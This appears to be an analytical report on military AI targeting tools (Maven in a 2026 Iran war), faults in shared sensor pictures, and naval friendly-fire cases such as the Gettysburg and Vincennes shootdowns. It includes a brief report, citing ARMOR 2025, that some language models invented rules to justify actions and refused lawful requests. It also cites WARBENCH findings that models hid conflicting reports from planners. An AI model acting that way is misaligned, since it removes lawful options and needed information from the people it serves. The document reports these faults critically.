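Wartime use has real stakes, but researchers can't compare the results with those of a staff fighting the same war without AI. The best-known system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses machine learning to help find targets in images. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war that began in 2003.

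The comparison measures how many people it takes to do a given amount of targeting, not whether either group chose the right targets. Communications, surveillance and weapons also changed in the years between, so the whole hundredfold reduction in labour can't be attributed to AI. But even a much smaller reduction would matter on a ship, where every extra analyst needs a bunk and a console.

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, partly credits AI for the first day's total. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders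 in minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took.

These totals do not show how many targets the forces would have struck without Maven. The number struck also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles, and planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. The monthly total averages roughly 430 targets a day, less than half the first day's rate. This drop is consistent with a long list prepared in advance, but also with a shortage of weapons or a growing shortage of targets.

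Besides Maven, US forces used Grok, xAI's language model, in the strikes, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). By itself, this could mean anything from summarising reports to proposing targets. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technical specialists who built apps beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

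The clearest claim of a good outcome came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who told a Senate committee in May 2026 that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the previous 60 days (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Crews needed warnings about Iranian threats, but some of the intelligence was Top Secret, and people took 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's control station. A small team used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to the lower Secret level and deliver it in two to three seconds. People supervised the process instead of handling each item.

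Faster warnings could plausibly save aircraft, as long as they are correct and the software doesn't leave out something important. A drone flying at 300 km an hour covers 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning that slow could easily arrive after the drone had flown into range of a missile battery.

Conley said the command had data to support the claim but gave no number of aircraft. To produce a convincing estimate, analysts would have to identify flights that changed course because of a fast warning, then work out how many of those aircraft Iranian forces would otherwise have shot down. Seck notes that hostile fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10. That count excludes friendly-fire losses and can't show how many other aircraft the tool saved.

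### From faster strikes to better outcomes

Sorting the evidence by what it measures shows how little of it concerns outcomes.

| Evidence | Speed | Volume | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par" with humans | Not reported |
| DASH 2 | Under 10 seconds per recommendation | 30 times as many options | "On par", with some unworkable plans | Not reported |
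| DASH 3 | Under 1 minute, against 19 | No figure | 97% for the best system, 48% for people | Not reported |
| MASH | Faster, in early analysis | Five or six taskings instead of one, by one crew's estimate | No figure | Not reported |
| Brazilian pilot | 7.1 to 20.3 minutes, against 15 to 42 | Not tested | 8 of 10, against 8 to 10 | Not tested |
| Maven in the Iran war | Minutes instead of hours or days | 13,000 targets in a month | No figure | No measured effect |
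| Special operations tool | 2–3 seconds, against 20–30 minutes | No figure | No figure | "Saved a lot of aircraft", with no number |

An accuracy rate for Maven would be especially useful after the US airstrike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed 157 people, according to a United Nations mission. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, and the role of AI remained unresolved. If Maven did recommend the school, the original mistake could have been in the data, in the software's interpretation of it or in a rule someone had set, and the reviewers missed it. One strike does not give an error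 rate, but at 13,000 targets a month, even one error in 1,000 would put 13 wrong targets on the list.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a similar concern from a Ukrainian drone developer, who saw the school strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

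*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, is a rare attempt to measure outcomes. It examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the US began using AI in targeting. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes, their locations or the rules for approving them may also have changed. But it counts against the assumption that better data processing automatically protects civilians.

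The broadest measure is whether the strikes achieve the war's aims. Nearly nine months after the first 1,000 strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems mainly help forces generate as many high-value targets as possible. He said leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their developers programmed them to do. The course of the war does not show whether Maven's recommendations were accurate, and a targeting tool can't be blamed for a poor strategy.

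## How can a shared picture become wrong?

Targeting and planning tools work from data that other systems supply, so a reasonable recommendation can still be dangerous if the shared picture is wrong. Some faults are obvious on the display, such as two symbols for one aircraft, but others leave it looking normal.

| Fault | Cause | What the operator sees | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing data | Slow processing, a lost link or a blocked sensor | A symbol that lags behind the aircraft or keeps to its old course | Check the age of the last measurement |
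| Misaligned sensors | An error in position, direction, calibration or time | Two tracks for one aircraft, or one track in the wrong place | Look for steady offsets between units, or track an object whose path is known |
| Swapped tracks | Aircraft too close together for the sensors to separate | Often nothing unusual | Look for impossible turns, and identify both aircraft again once they separate |
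| Stale or lost identity | A label outlives its evidence, or disappears when the track number changes | A firm label, or none, with no reason given | Check when the label was set and on what evidence |
| Misleading IFF silence | A faulty transponder or interrogator | No reply from a friendly aircraft | Challenge aircraft already known to be friendly |
| Distribution shift | Conditions unlike the training data | Missed or false contacts with high confidence scores | Watch for changes in the mix of outputs, and check samples by hand |
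| Invented output | A language model fills a gap | Fluent, plausible text | Compare it with source documents and fixed limits |
| Deception | An opponent supplies false signals or reports | A consistent but false picture | Compare different kinds of sensor |
| Copied error | One unit's mistake travels over the network | Agreement on every screen | Trace the information to its original source |
| Mismatched systems | Different formats or software versions | Missing details or altered labels | Test the exact combination in use |

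### Late and misaligned data

Sensors on a warship report at different intervals, and its links can fail without warning, as John Babick points out in a July 2026 article on shipboard AI in CIMSEC's *Future Tech*. When reports stop, a tracking program normally keeps moving the symbol along its last known course. If an aircraft flying at 250 m a second turns sharply through 90 degrees just after its last report, then twenty seconds later its symbol will be 7 km from its real position but still moving smoothly across the screen. The program's uncertainty estimate should have grown by then, but this helps the crew only if the display shows it.

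A late report is harder to notice than a missing one. Koyak (2000), in *Joint Interoperability of Theater Missile Defense Systems*, studied missile-defence tests by the US military's interoperability test command. He recommended measuring track latency, the difference between the time on a report and the time when the object was at the reported position. In his example, a missile with a 600 km range reaches the ground at about 8,500 km an hour. Near impact, an unrecorded delay of half a second would misplace it by 1.2 km, even if the radar and its clock were perfect.

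Aircraft are slower, but a delay can still split a track in two. In the earlier 40 km example, the ship predicted that a jet would be 40.0 km away and the radar aircraft reported 40.6 km. The gap of 0.6 km was 1.2 combined standard deviations, so the reports matched. If the radar aircraft's report is four seconds old but is stamped with the current time, the result changes. The jet was 1 km farther away four seconds ago, so the report puts it at 41.6 km. The gap is now 1.6 km, or 3.2 combined standard deviations. Two sound reports of one aircraft would differ by that much only about once in 700 times. This exceeds the matching limit of 2.6, so the computer starts a second track and the crew sees two aircraft. Any other alignment error of 1 km in the same direction would have the same effect.

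An equal error in the opposite direction would be harder to notice. The report would put the jet at 39.6 km, only 0.8 standard deviations from the prediction, so the match would look better than it did with correct alignment. The filter would place the jet at 39.9 km instead of 40.2 km, with the same stated uncertainty. No duplicate would appear to warn anyone, so a display without duplicates is weak evidence that the sensors are aligned.

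Koyak lists four sources of misalignment, and each produces a different pattern of errors, which helps engineers find the cause. If a ship has its own position wrong, all its tracks shift by the same distance in the same direction. If its sensor has the wrong orientation, the tracks rotate around the ship, so those of distant objects shift most. A wrong clock displaces the tracks of fast objects more than those of slow ones, and poor calibration can distort range, angle or both. Software can check for these errors continuously. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes a common method that reconstructs each unit's approximate measurements from its tracks and compares them.

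*On Universal Sensor Registration* (Sigalov, 2018) explains that with only two sensors, such comparisons can reveal only the error of one relative to the other. If the ship and the radar aircraft disagree by 1 km, engineers can't tell from that alone which is wrong. They can often find out by using three or more sensors, or an object whose real path is known. Koyak proposed a test that uses known objects. The units first track targets together, then align themselves on the known objects and repeat the test. The improvement shows how much of the original problem came from misalignment.

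### Duplicate, false and swapped tracks

In *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), the US joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force set out how to score a shared air picture. It distinguished ambiguous tracks, where one object has several tracks, from spurious tracks, which represent no object. The two have different causes and remedies. Spurious tracks are hard to count in a live exercise because analysts can't always tell a false track from an airliner that nobody was monitoring.

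Duplicate tracks can also cause identification errors. Suppose the crew had labelled the jet in the 40 km example as friendly before the misaligned report arrived. The second track starts without that label, and an operator or a fixed rule may later mark it hostile, leaving the same jet with both labels. The task force calls an object's identity ambiguous when at least one of its tracks is labelled correctly and at least one incorrectly.

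Labels are attached to track numbers, so they depend on each number staying with the same aircraft. If a system drops a track and picks the aircraft up again under a new number, information attached to the old number may be lost. The task force therefore measures how often an object's track number changes and how long its longest unbroken track lasts. In a swap, by contrast, the numbers and labels are kept but end up on the wrong aircraft.

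Tracks can also jump when one unit takes over reporting from another. On Link 16, the unit with the best track reports it to everyone else. Koyak explains that each unit calculates its own quality score from its stated errors, and that an undetected alignment error can leave this score too high. Suppose one ship's radar has random errors of 0.3 km and an undetected alignment error of 1 km, while another's has random errors of 0.4 km and is well aligned. The first ship reports the track, although its typical error is more than twice as large. If the second ship then takes over, the aircraft's symbol jumps by about 1 km. If updates are two seconds apart, the jump looks like an extra 500 m a second on top of the aircraft's real speed. A simple check for impossible speeds could catch it.

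The test command saw faults typical of misalignment. Some objects had several tracks, valid tracks disappeared too early, and other tracks represented nothing real or followed physically implausible paths. Koyak wrote that biased measurements could enter the network while meeting "virtually no firewalls". These tests took place by 2000 and concerned ballistic missiles, and later versions of the message standard may have closed some of the gaps. But any network that ranks units by their own accuracy estimates is vulnerable to a precise but misaligned unit that rates its own accuracy highly.

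### What an unanswered IFF challenge means

Even when each track follows the right aircraft, the crew may draw the wrong conclusion about its identity. In a hypothetical example, 90% of the aircraft approaching a ship are friendly and 10% are hostile. The hostile aircraft never answer an IFF challenge, and the friendly aircraft, which all have working equipment, fail to answer 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 aircraft, all 100 hostile ones and 18 of the 900 friendly ones don't answer. An aircraft that doesn't answer therefore has an 18 in 118, or 15%, chance of being friendly.

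Now suppose that faulty equipment leaves friendly aircraft silent half the time. Of the same 1,000 aircraft, 450 friendly and 100 hostile ones stay silent, so a silent aircraft has an 82% chance of being friendly. The fault reverses the conclusion, but the operator sees the same thing in both cases and may not know whether the equipment is working.

A less severe fault can also change the answer. With these numbers, a silent aircraft is as likely to be friendly as hostile once friends fail to answer one time in nine. If the crew thinks there is even a 10% chance that the equipment has the severe fault, the chance that a silent aircraft is a friend rises from 15% to 38%.

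Repeating the challenge may not help, because a broken transponder will fail again and a second silence adds almost no information. A program that treats the two silences as independent would wrongly cut the probability that the contact is friendly from 15% to 0.4%. This is the same mistake as counting a relayed radar report twice.

A fault in the ship's own interrogator is easier to find than a broken transponder on a single jet because it affects many aircraft at once. Suppose the crew challenges 20 aircraft it knows are friendly. If the equipment is working, three or more will fail to reply less than 1% of the time, so three missing replies are a strong sign of a fault. When only one jet has a broken transponder, the crew needs other evidence, such as a radio call or a record of where the jet took off.

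### Learned models in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms. If x is the sensor data and y the correct label, the main ones are:

| Form | What changes | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x) | A camera model trained on daylight images works at night |
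| Label shift | How common each class is, p(y), while each class looks the same as before | A model trained on equal numbers of hostile and civilian aircraft meets peacetime traffic |
| Concept shift | The correct label for the same data, p(y given x) | Hostile aircraft start to use a route that only airliners used before |

Covariate shift can in principle be detected from the sensor data, because the data look different. Concept shift may not be detectable this way, since an aircraft on the airway looks just as it did last month even though its meaning has changed. Someone has to learn of that change from another source.

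A model's confidence is a poor warning of these problems. A well-calibrated detector is right about 90% of the time when its average confidence is 90%, but a detector that is well calibrated in training may not stay that way. Zang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), using recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, made over four days as the sea varied from nearly smooth to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on data from one recording of about a minute, and tested each on the 70 recordings from other hours.

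They then estimated each detector's error rate from its average confidence and compared the estimate with the actual rate. The estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points when the detectors only had to separate targets from echoes off the sea, and by 38 points when they had to choose among five classes. These averages give equal weight to easy and hard conditions. The estimates were usually too low, and the gap grew as the detectors' performance fell, so an operator would get the least warning when a detector was doing worst.

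The experiment shows that a change in the sea alone can make a learned detector both wrong and confident. Its figures don't predict how a naval radar would perform, because the targets were cargo ships, two buoys and a simulated object, and a detector for real use would presumably learn from more than a minute of data.

Zang and colleagues also tried two new ways to monitor a detector without knowing the right answers. Both compare the mix of classes in the detector's outputs with the mix in its training data, and treat a large difference as a sign of error. Their estimates came within about 2 to 10 percentage points of the true error rate. But the methods' mathematical guarantee assumes that the real mix hasn't changed, so a sudden rise in hostile contacts at the start of an attack could look like a failing detector. The methods can also miss errors that cancel out. If a detector labelled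 ten ships as buoys and ten buoys as ships, the totals would still look right.

Confirmed labels would solve this problem, but they rarely arrive in time because somebody has to check the echoes by hand, compare other sources or wait for later analysis. Combat data are even scarcer. Koyak noted that few recordings of real missile flights were available for building simulators, and warned that a defence trained mainly on simulated attacks might perform worse than expected in a real one. He suggested giving the simulator the starting conditions of a real flight and checking whether the real path falls within the range of paths it produces. This test can show that a simulator is unrealistic, but it can't provide examples of missiles that an enemy has never fired.

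### Invented and invalid output from language models

A language model can produce a wrong answer that reads like a right one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested how nine models plan when information is missing or contradictory. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly units. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did as follows:

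| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced with contradictory reports | 0.48 |

Li and colleagues found that replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports did slightly more harm than removing 60% of it. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict, so a commander reading the resulting plan might never learn that the reports disagreed. When too much information was missing, the models often relied on the simple numbers that remained, such as troop counts, instead of requesting more information or becoming more cautious.

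The scores call for some caution because three of the nine models tested also did the scoring, using checklists written by military law experts. The study did not compare the models with human planners, and people also do worse with bad information. Most of the scenarios were on land, and newer models may cope better. Hiding a conflict is more worrying than the size of the drop in scores, because it removes the information a person would need to catch the mistake.

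Navies may be tempted to equip ships with smaller models that run without an outside connection. The three small models in the study scored only 0.17 to 0.22 with complete information. Compressing them to save memory lowered their scores, in one case from 0.22 to 0.12. A ship's computers could probably run much larger models than these, but the results show why a navy can't rely on a test of a large model in a data centre to judge the version installed aboard.

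*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military doctrine, describes two other faults. Some models invented rules or constraints when they had to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. A commander can see a refusal, but an invented rule could eliminate a lawful option before the commander knew the option existed.

Babick proposes restricting software that gives procedural advice to verified, controlled documents, because a model may otherwise produce plausible guidance from its general training. This makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is right. Dantas and colleagues, who ran the Brazilian pilot study, suggest that when a small model writes out its reasons before answering, an early mistake can lead it to a wrong answer that fits what it has already written. A well-argued explanation may therefore have contributed to the error.

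Other output is accurate in every detail but doesn't work as a plan. In DASH 2, for example, software proposed an infrared weapon for cloudy weather. A fixed program can catch this kind of error if somebody has written the relevant limit into it and the weather data are current.

### Deception and false position signals

The faults described so far are accidental, but an opponent can cause similar ones deliberately, when and where they do the most harm. Fusion handles random errors well because they tend to cancel out across many reports. Deliberate errors needn't cancel out, and a filter that averages a hundred false measurements will produce a very precise but false position.

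False satellite-navigation signals can cause a ship to report the wrong position for itself. Its radar may be working perfectly, but every contact it reports to the network will be off by the same amount. The crew sees a normal display because the contacts are still in the right places relative to the ship. Other units may see duplicate contacts, or a group of tracks shifted in one direction. To detect the error, the crew can compare the satellite position with a source that doesn't use the same signals, such as inertial navigation (which works from the ship's own measured movements) or a radar fix on a coastline.

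A vessel can also make the shared picture wrong by broadcasting a false name and position to pass for a merchant ship. If honest and dishonest vessels are equally likely to send a certain message, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the odds that the vessel is honest. A model trained only on honest traffic will give the message far too much weight, and the operator will see what looks like a routine contact with good supporting data.

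The most useful defence is to compare sources that an opponent would have to deceive separately. A broadcast position, a radar echo and a camera image are fairly independent evidence, but several databases that all copied the broadcast count as a single source. This check works only if the fusion system keeps the disagreement and shows it to someone, since software that resolves every conflict automatically may discard the only sign of deception.

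### One error on every screen

On a network, a copied mistake can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a destroyer wrongly labels a friendly jet hostile and the label reaches three other ships. A captain who checks with the other ships will hear that all four displays agree. If the four crews had each identified the jet independently and each was wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all four were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. If three of them received the destroyer's label instead, the chance would be 1 in 10.

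The SIAP task force avoided this confusion by measuring agreement and correctness separately. Its measure of agreement, commonality, is the share of tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity. A fleet could score 100% on commonality even if every ship displayed the same friendly jet as hostile. In an instrumented exercise, analysts know where the aircraft are and can score correctness directly. For cases where analysts lack that knowledge, the task force suggested comparing units with one another or checking whether each unit's picture stays consistent over time. Neither check will reveal an error that every unit received early and has kept.

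Common software has a similar drawback, because a flaw in CEC's shared fusion program can mislead every unit in the same way. Koyak described the opposite problem in looser networks, where each system used its own matching rules and outsiders couldn't inspect them, so faults were hard to trace. He proposed testing each system alone as well as in the network, so that testers could see what it tracked before other units influenced it. A second learned model isn't automatically an independent check either. Zang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same design and training data can make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes performance look better than it is.

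The links between systems can also change the meaning of correct data. Link 16 grades track quality from 0 to 15, while the older Link 11 used 0 to 7 and gave no instructions for calculating the grade. Koyak reports that some tests mixed messages from both. A program that compared the raw numbers would rank a middling Link 16 grade of 8 above Link 11's top grade of 7, and could give the reporting role to the worse track. *Common Message Sets Across Data Links*, a project description from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that a track may lose most of its properties when it moves to another link. The receiving crew might see a symbol in the right place but lack the details that would justify or rule out using a weapon.

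Software updates can break connections that used to work. Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) reports that software on the cruisers Vicksburg and Hue City did not work properly with other systems in the 1990s, and the Navy had to delay deciding on full production of CEC. Good data can also fail between the computer and the operator. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still had concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar.

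Finding such faults requires testing the systems together. But according to DOT&E, the Navy's testers ran no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships in fiscal year 2024, and the Navy expected to finish that evaluation in fiscal year 2026.

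## What do friendly-fire cases show about integrated air and naval defence?

Testers usually look for faults one at a time, but in combat several can occur together. This happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman and destroyed one. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation nearly a year later, and press accounts quote it at length. Official inquiries also cover three earlier cases: the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, two US Army helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994, and a British jet that a Patriot missile battery destroyed in 2003. In each case, the force had information that weighed against firing, but the person who fired either didn't have it or didn't act on it.

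### The night of the Gettysburg shootdown

Gettysburg was the air defence commander for Truman's strike group, so its crew had to tell the group's own aircraft from attackers. They had little practice at this. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' finding that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a ten-day joint training voyage to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that one strike group official told investigators there was never a chance to discover that something did not work and try something else.

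The cruiser Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the group's first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, and its crew took no part in planning them. Members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes, the plan for the jets' return or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing's air-defence briefing went out without the air defence commander's full approval and did not reach every unit. A crew that knows which aircraft are due, when and by which route can often recognize them even with poor equipment, but Gettysburg's crew had poor equipment and lacked that knowledge.

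Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. The ship's IFF system intermittently displayed old replies, failed to show replies to Mode 5 (the encrypted military challenge), produced false tracks that spiralled, and failed to match IFF replies with CEC's tracks. The last is an association fault, in which the reply and the track can both be correct but the operator sees an aircraft with no identity. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

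The strikes began at around 5 p.m. UTC on 21 December. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

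As the jets returned to the carrier, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information center changed over. At about the same time, the ship reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, its IFF malfunctioned, and the E-2D overhead had radar trouble. The new watch did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). People on the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which implied that anything still flying towards the carrier was not a friendly aircraft. When two Super Hornets appeared on the display as unknown contacts, the team took them for cruise missiles.

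Gettysburg fired one missile at each jet between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second crew stayed in their aircraft, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed blue friendly symbols on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who ran the watch for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order might have come too late for the first jet, but the second engagement followed about a minute after the first. Investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped the second engagement, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming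 missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Command by negation allowed the admiral to veto such engagements, and at least one display on the admiral's side was correct, but nobody used the veto in time.

### Was CEC working, and what time was it?

Published accounts disagree on when the shootdown happened. The War Zone puts it shortly before 2 a.m. local time, and a retired captain writing about the case says around 3 a.m. Defense-Aerospace gives 11:25 p.m. local time, which appears to be the investigation's Zulu time with the wrong label. The local time in Yemen, three hours ahead of Zulu, was 2:25 a.m. on 22 December. The time zone matters when reconstructing the failures, because comparing Link 16's return in Zulu time with the shot in local time would suggest that the link had been back for more than five hours when Gettysburg fired, rather than a little over two.

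It is less clear whether CEC was working that night. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that it was down and that the crew knew this but had not reported it. He relied on people who knew parts of the story and wrote months before the Navy released its findings.

The published extracts neither confirm nor refute this. Investigators found that IFF replies were not matching CEC's tracks, so CEC must have been producing tracks at some point in the deployment. Another extract lists deficiencies in the ship's IFF, "CDEC" (probably a misprint for CEC) and Link 16 position messages, but a deficient CEC could have been either off or running with bad connections. Business Insider adds that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, including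 in identification and mutual tracking. The safest conclusion is that CEC was not giving the watch reliable identities, whether or not it was running at 11:25.

Eyer goes too far in thinking that a working CEC would have removed any chance of the mistake by showing exactly what the jet was. Grant noted that crews using CEC still had to infer the identity of many aircraft. If IFF replies were not attaching to its tracks, CEC could have shown the jet's precise position but not its identity. It would have been more useful during the helicopter landing, when other ships' radars could have maintained the jets' tracks.

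That gap may have been decisive. By Eyer's account, one of Gettysburg's operators received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. This is the lost-label fault that the SIAP task force's measures were meant to detect.

Another operator recognized the jet from its radar transmissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the ship's command software. Eyer says that IFF replies and Link 16 position messages were also getting stuck there. If so, three kinds of evidence that should have been independent all depended on one faulty program. The ship's last automatic safeguard had the same weakness. Before any launch, the missile system challenges the target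 and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply, so it would not block the shot if the reply failed to get through.

The published extracts don't confirm the stuck messages. However, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault concerned how systems worked together, was present "across the board" and needed a software fix. That description is consistent with Eyer's account.

### The finding against the captain and the repairs

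Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. (The War Zone quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake. For example, Eyer describes a woman who said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard.

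The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. The longer extracts suggest that the faults made a mistake likely but that people could still have prevented it. Investigators listed the faulty equipment among the circumstances of the decision, but held that the captain could have understood the faults and allowed for them.

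Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the group's equipment and level of training. Considering the total risk is sensible because each problem might have seemed tolerable alone. A crew that knows the flight plan can work around bad IFF, just as working IFF can help it cope with a poor briefing.

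The Navy has not said whom it punished. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Several accounts say he was relieved, but the Navy also uses that word for a routine handover. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't show whether the Navy removed him for cause.

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. A Navy officer said the software work was still in progress. He also said that more than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If the IFF fault was as widespread as he indicated, other ships had it too and did not shoot down their own aircraft, so the fault was not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. But the lack of a shootdown is weak evidence of safety. In February 2024 a German warship fired at a US drone by mistake and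 missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, although the data showed an aircraft climbing inside a civilian air corridor.

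The first mistake concerned IFF. The airliner was sending a Mode III reply, consistent with a civilian flight. Shortly after take-off, however, an operator detected at least one Mode II reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the contact was an F-14. The operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the area around the airfield, and this setting did not automatically follow the airliner. The weather that day could also carry signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from another aircraft on or near the ground. If so, the crew attached that aircraft's reply to the airliner's track. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the center questioned the F-14 label.

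The second mistake came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The captain had received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when an operator began to report that it was descending. It was above 13,000 feet and climbing. Three others supported the operator, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached this conclusion independently.

In an endorsement attached to the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that neither mistake was decisive. An attacker could use a civilian code, hide in an air corridor or attack from 13,000 feet, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. His argument is fair for each clue alone but less convincing for the clues together, because a climbing aircraft with a civilian code in a civilian corridor fits an airliner better than an attack. The investigating officer, Rear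 Admiral William Fogarty, gave more weight to the crew's state of mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes his conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a reposted account, adds that the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch.

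A clearer display might have prevented the shot. The chairman recommended showing on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending, so officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm reports like the one about altitude, especially when they arrive just before a decision to fire.

Officials judged Captain Will Rogers very differently from Hodges. The chairman considered what Rogers had in mind when he fired and concluded that he had no other prudent course. Investigators judged Hodges against all the information available to him, including what he had failed to notice or ask for. By that standard, the accurate altitude on Vincennes's own consoles would have counted against Rogers.

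### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye as Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died, according to GAO, which later reviewed the Air Force's investigation.

The F-15s' radars showed two low, slow contacts, and IFF challenges did not produce a consistent friendly reply. The helicopter crews were using a Mode I code meant for flights outside the zone, while the fighters were checking for the code used inside it. The F-15 pilots flew past for a closer look, mistook the helicopters for the hostile aircraft they expected to see, and fired.

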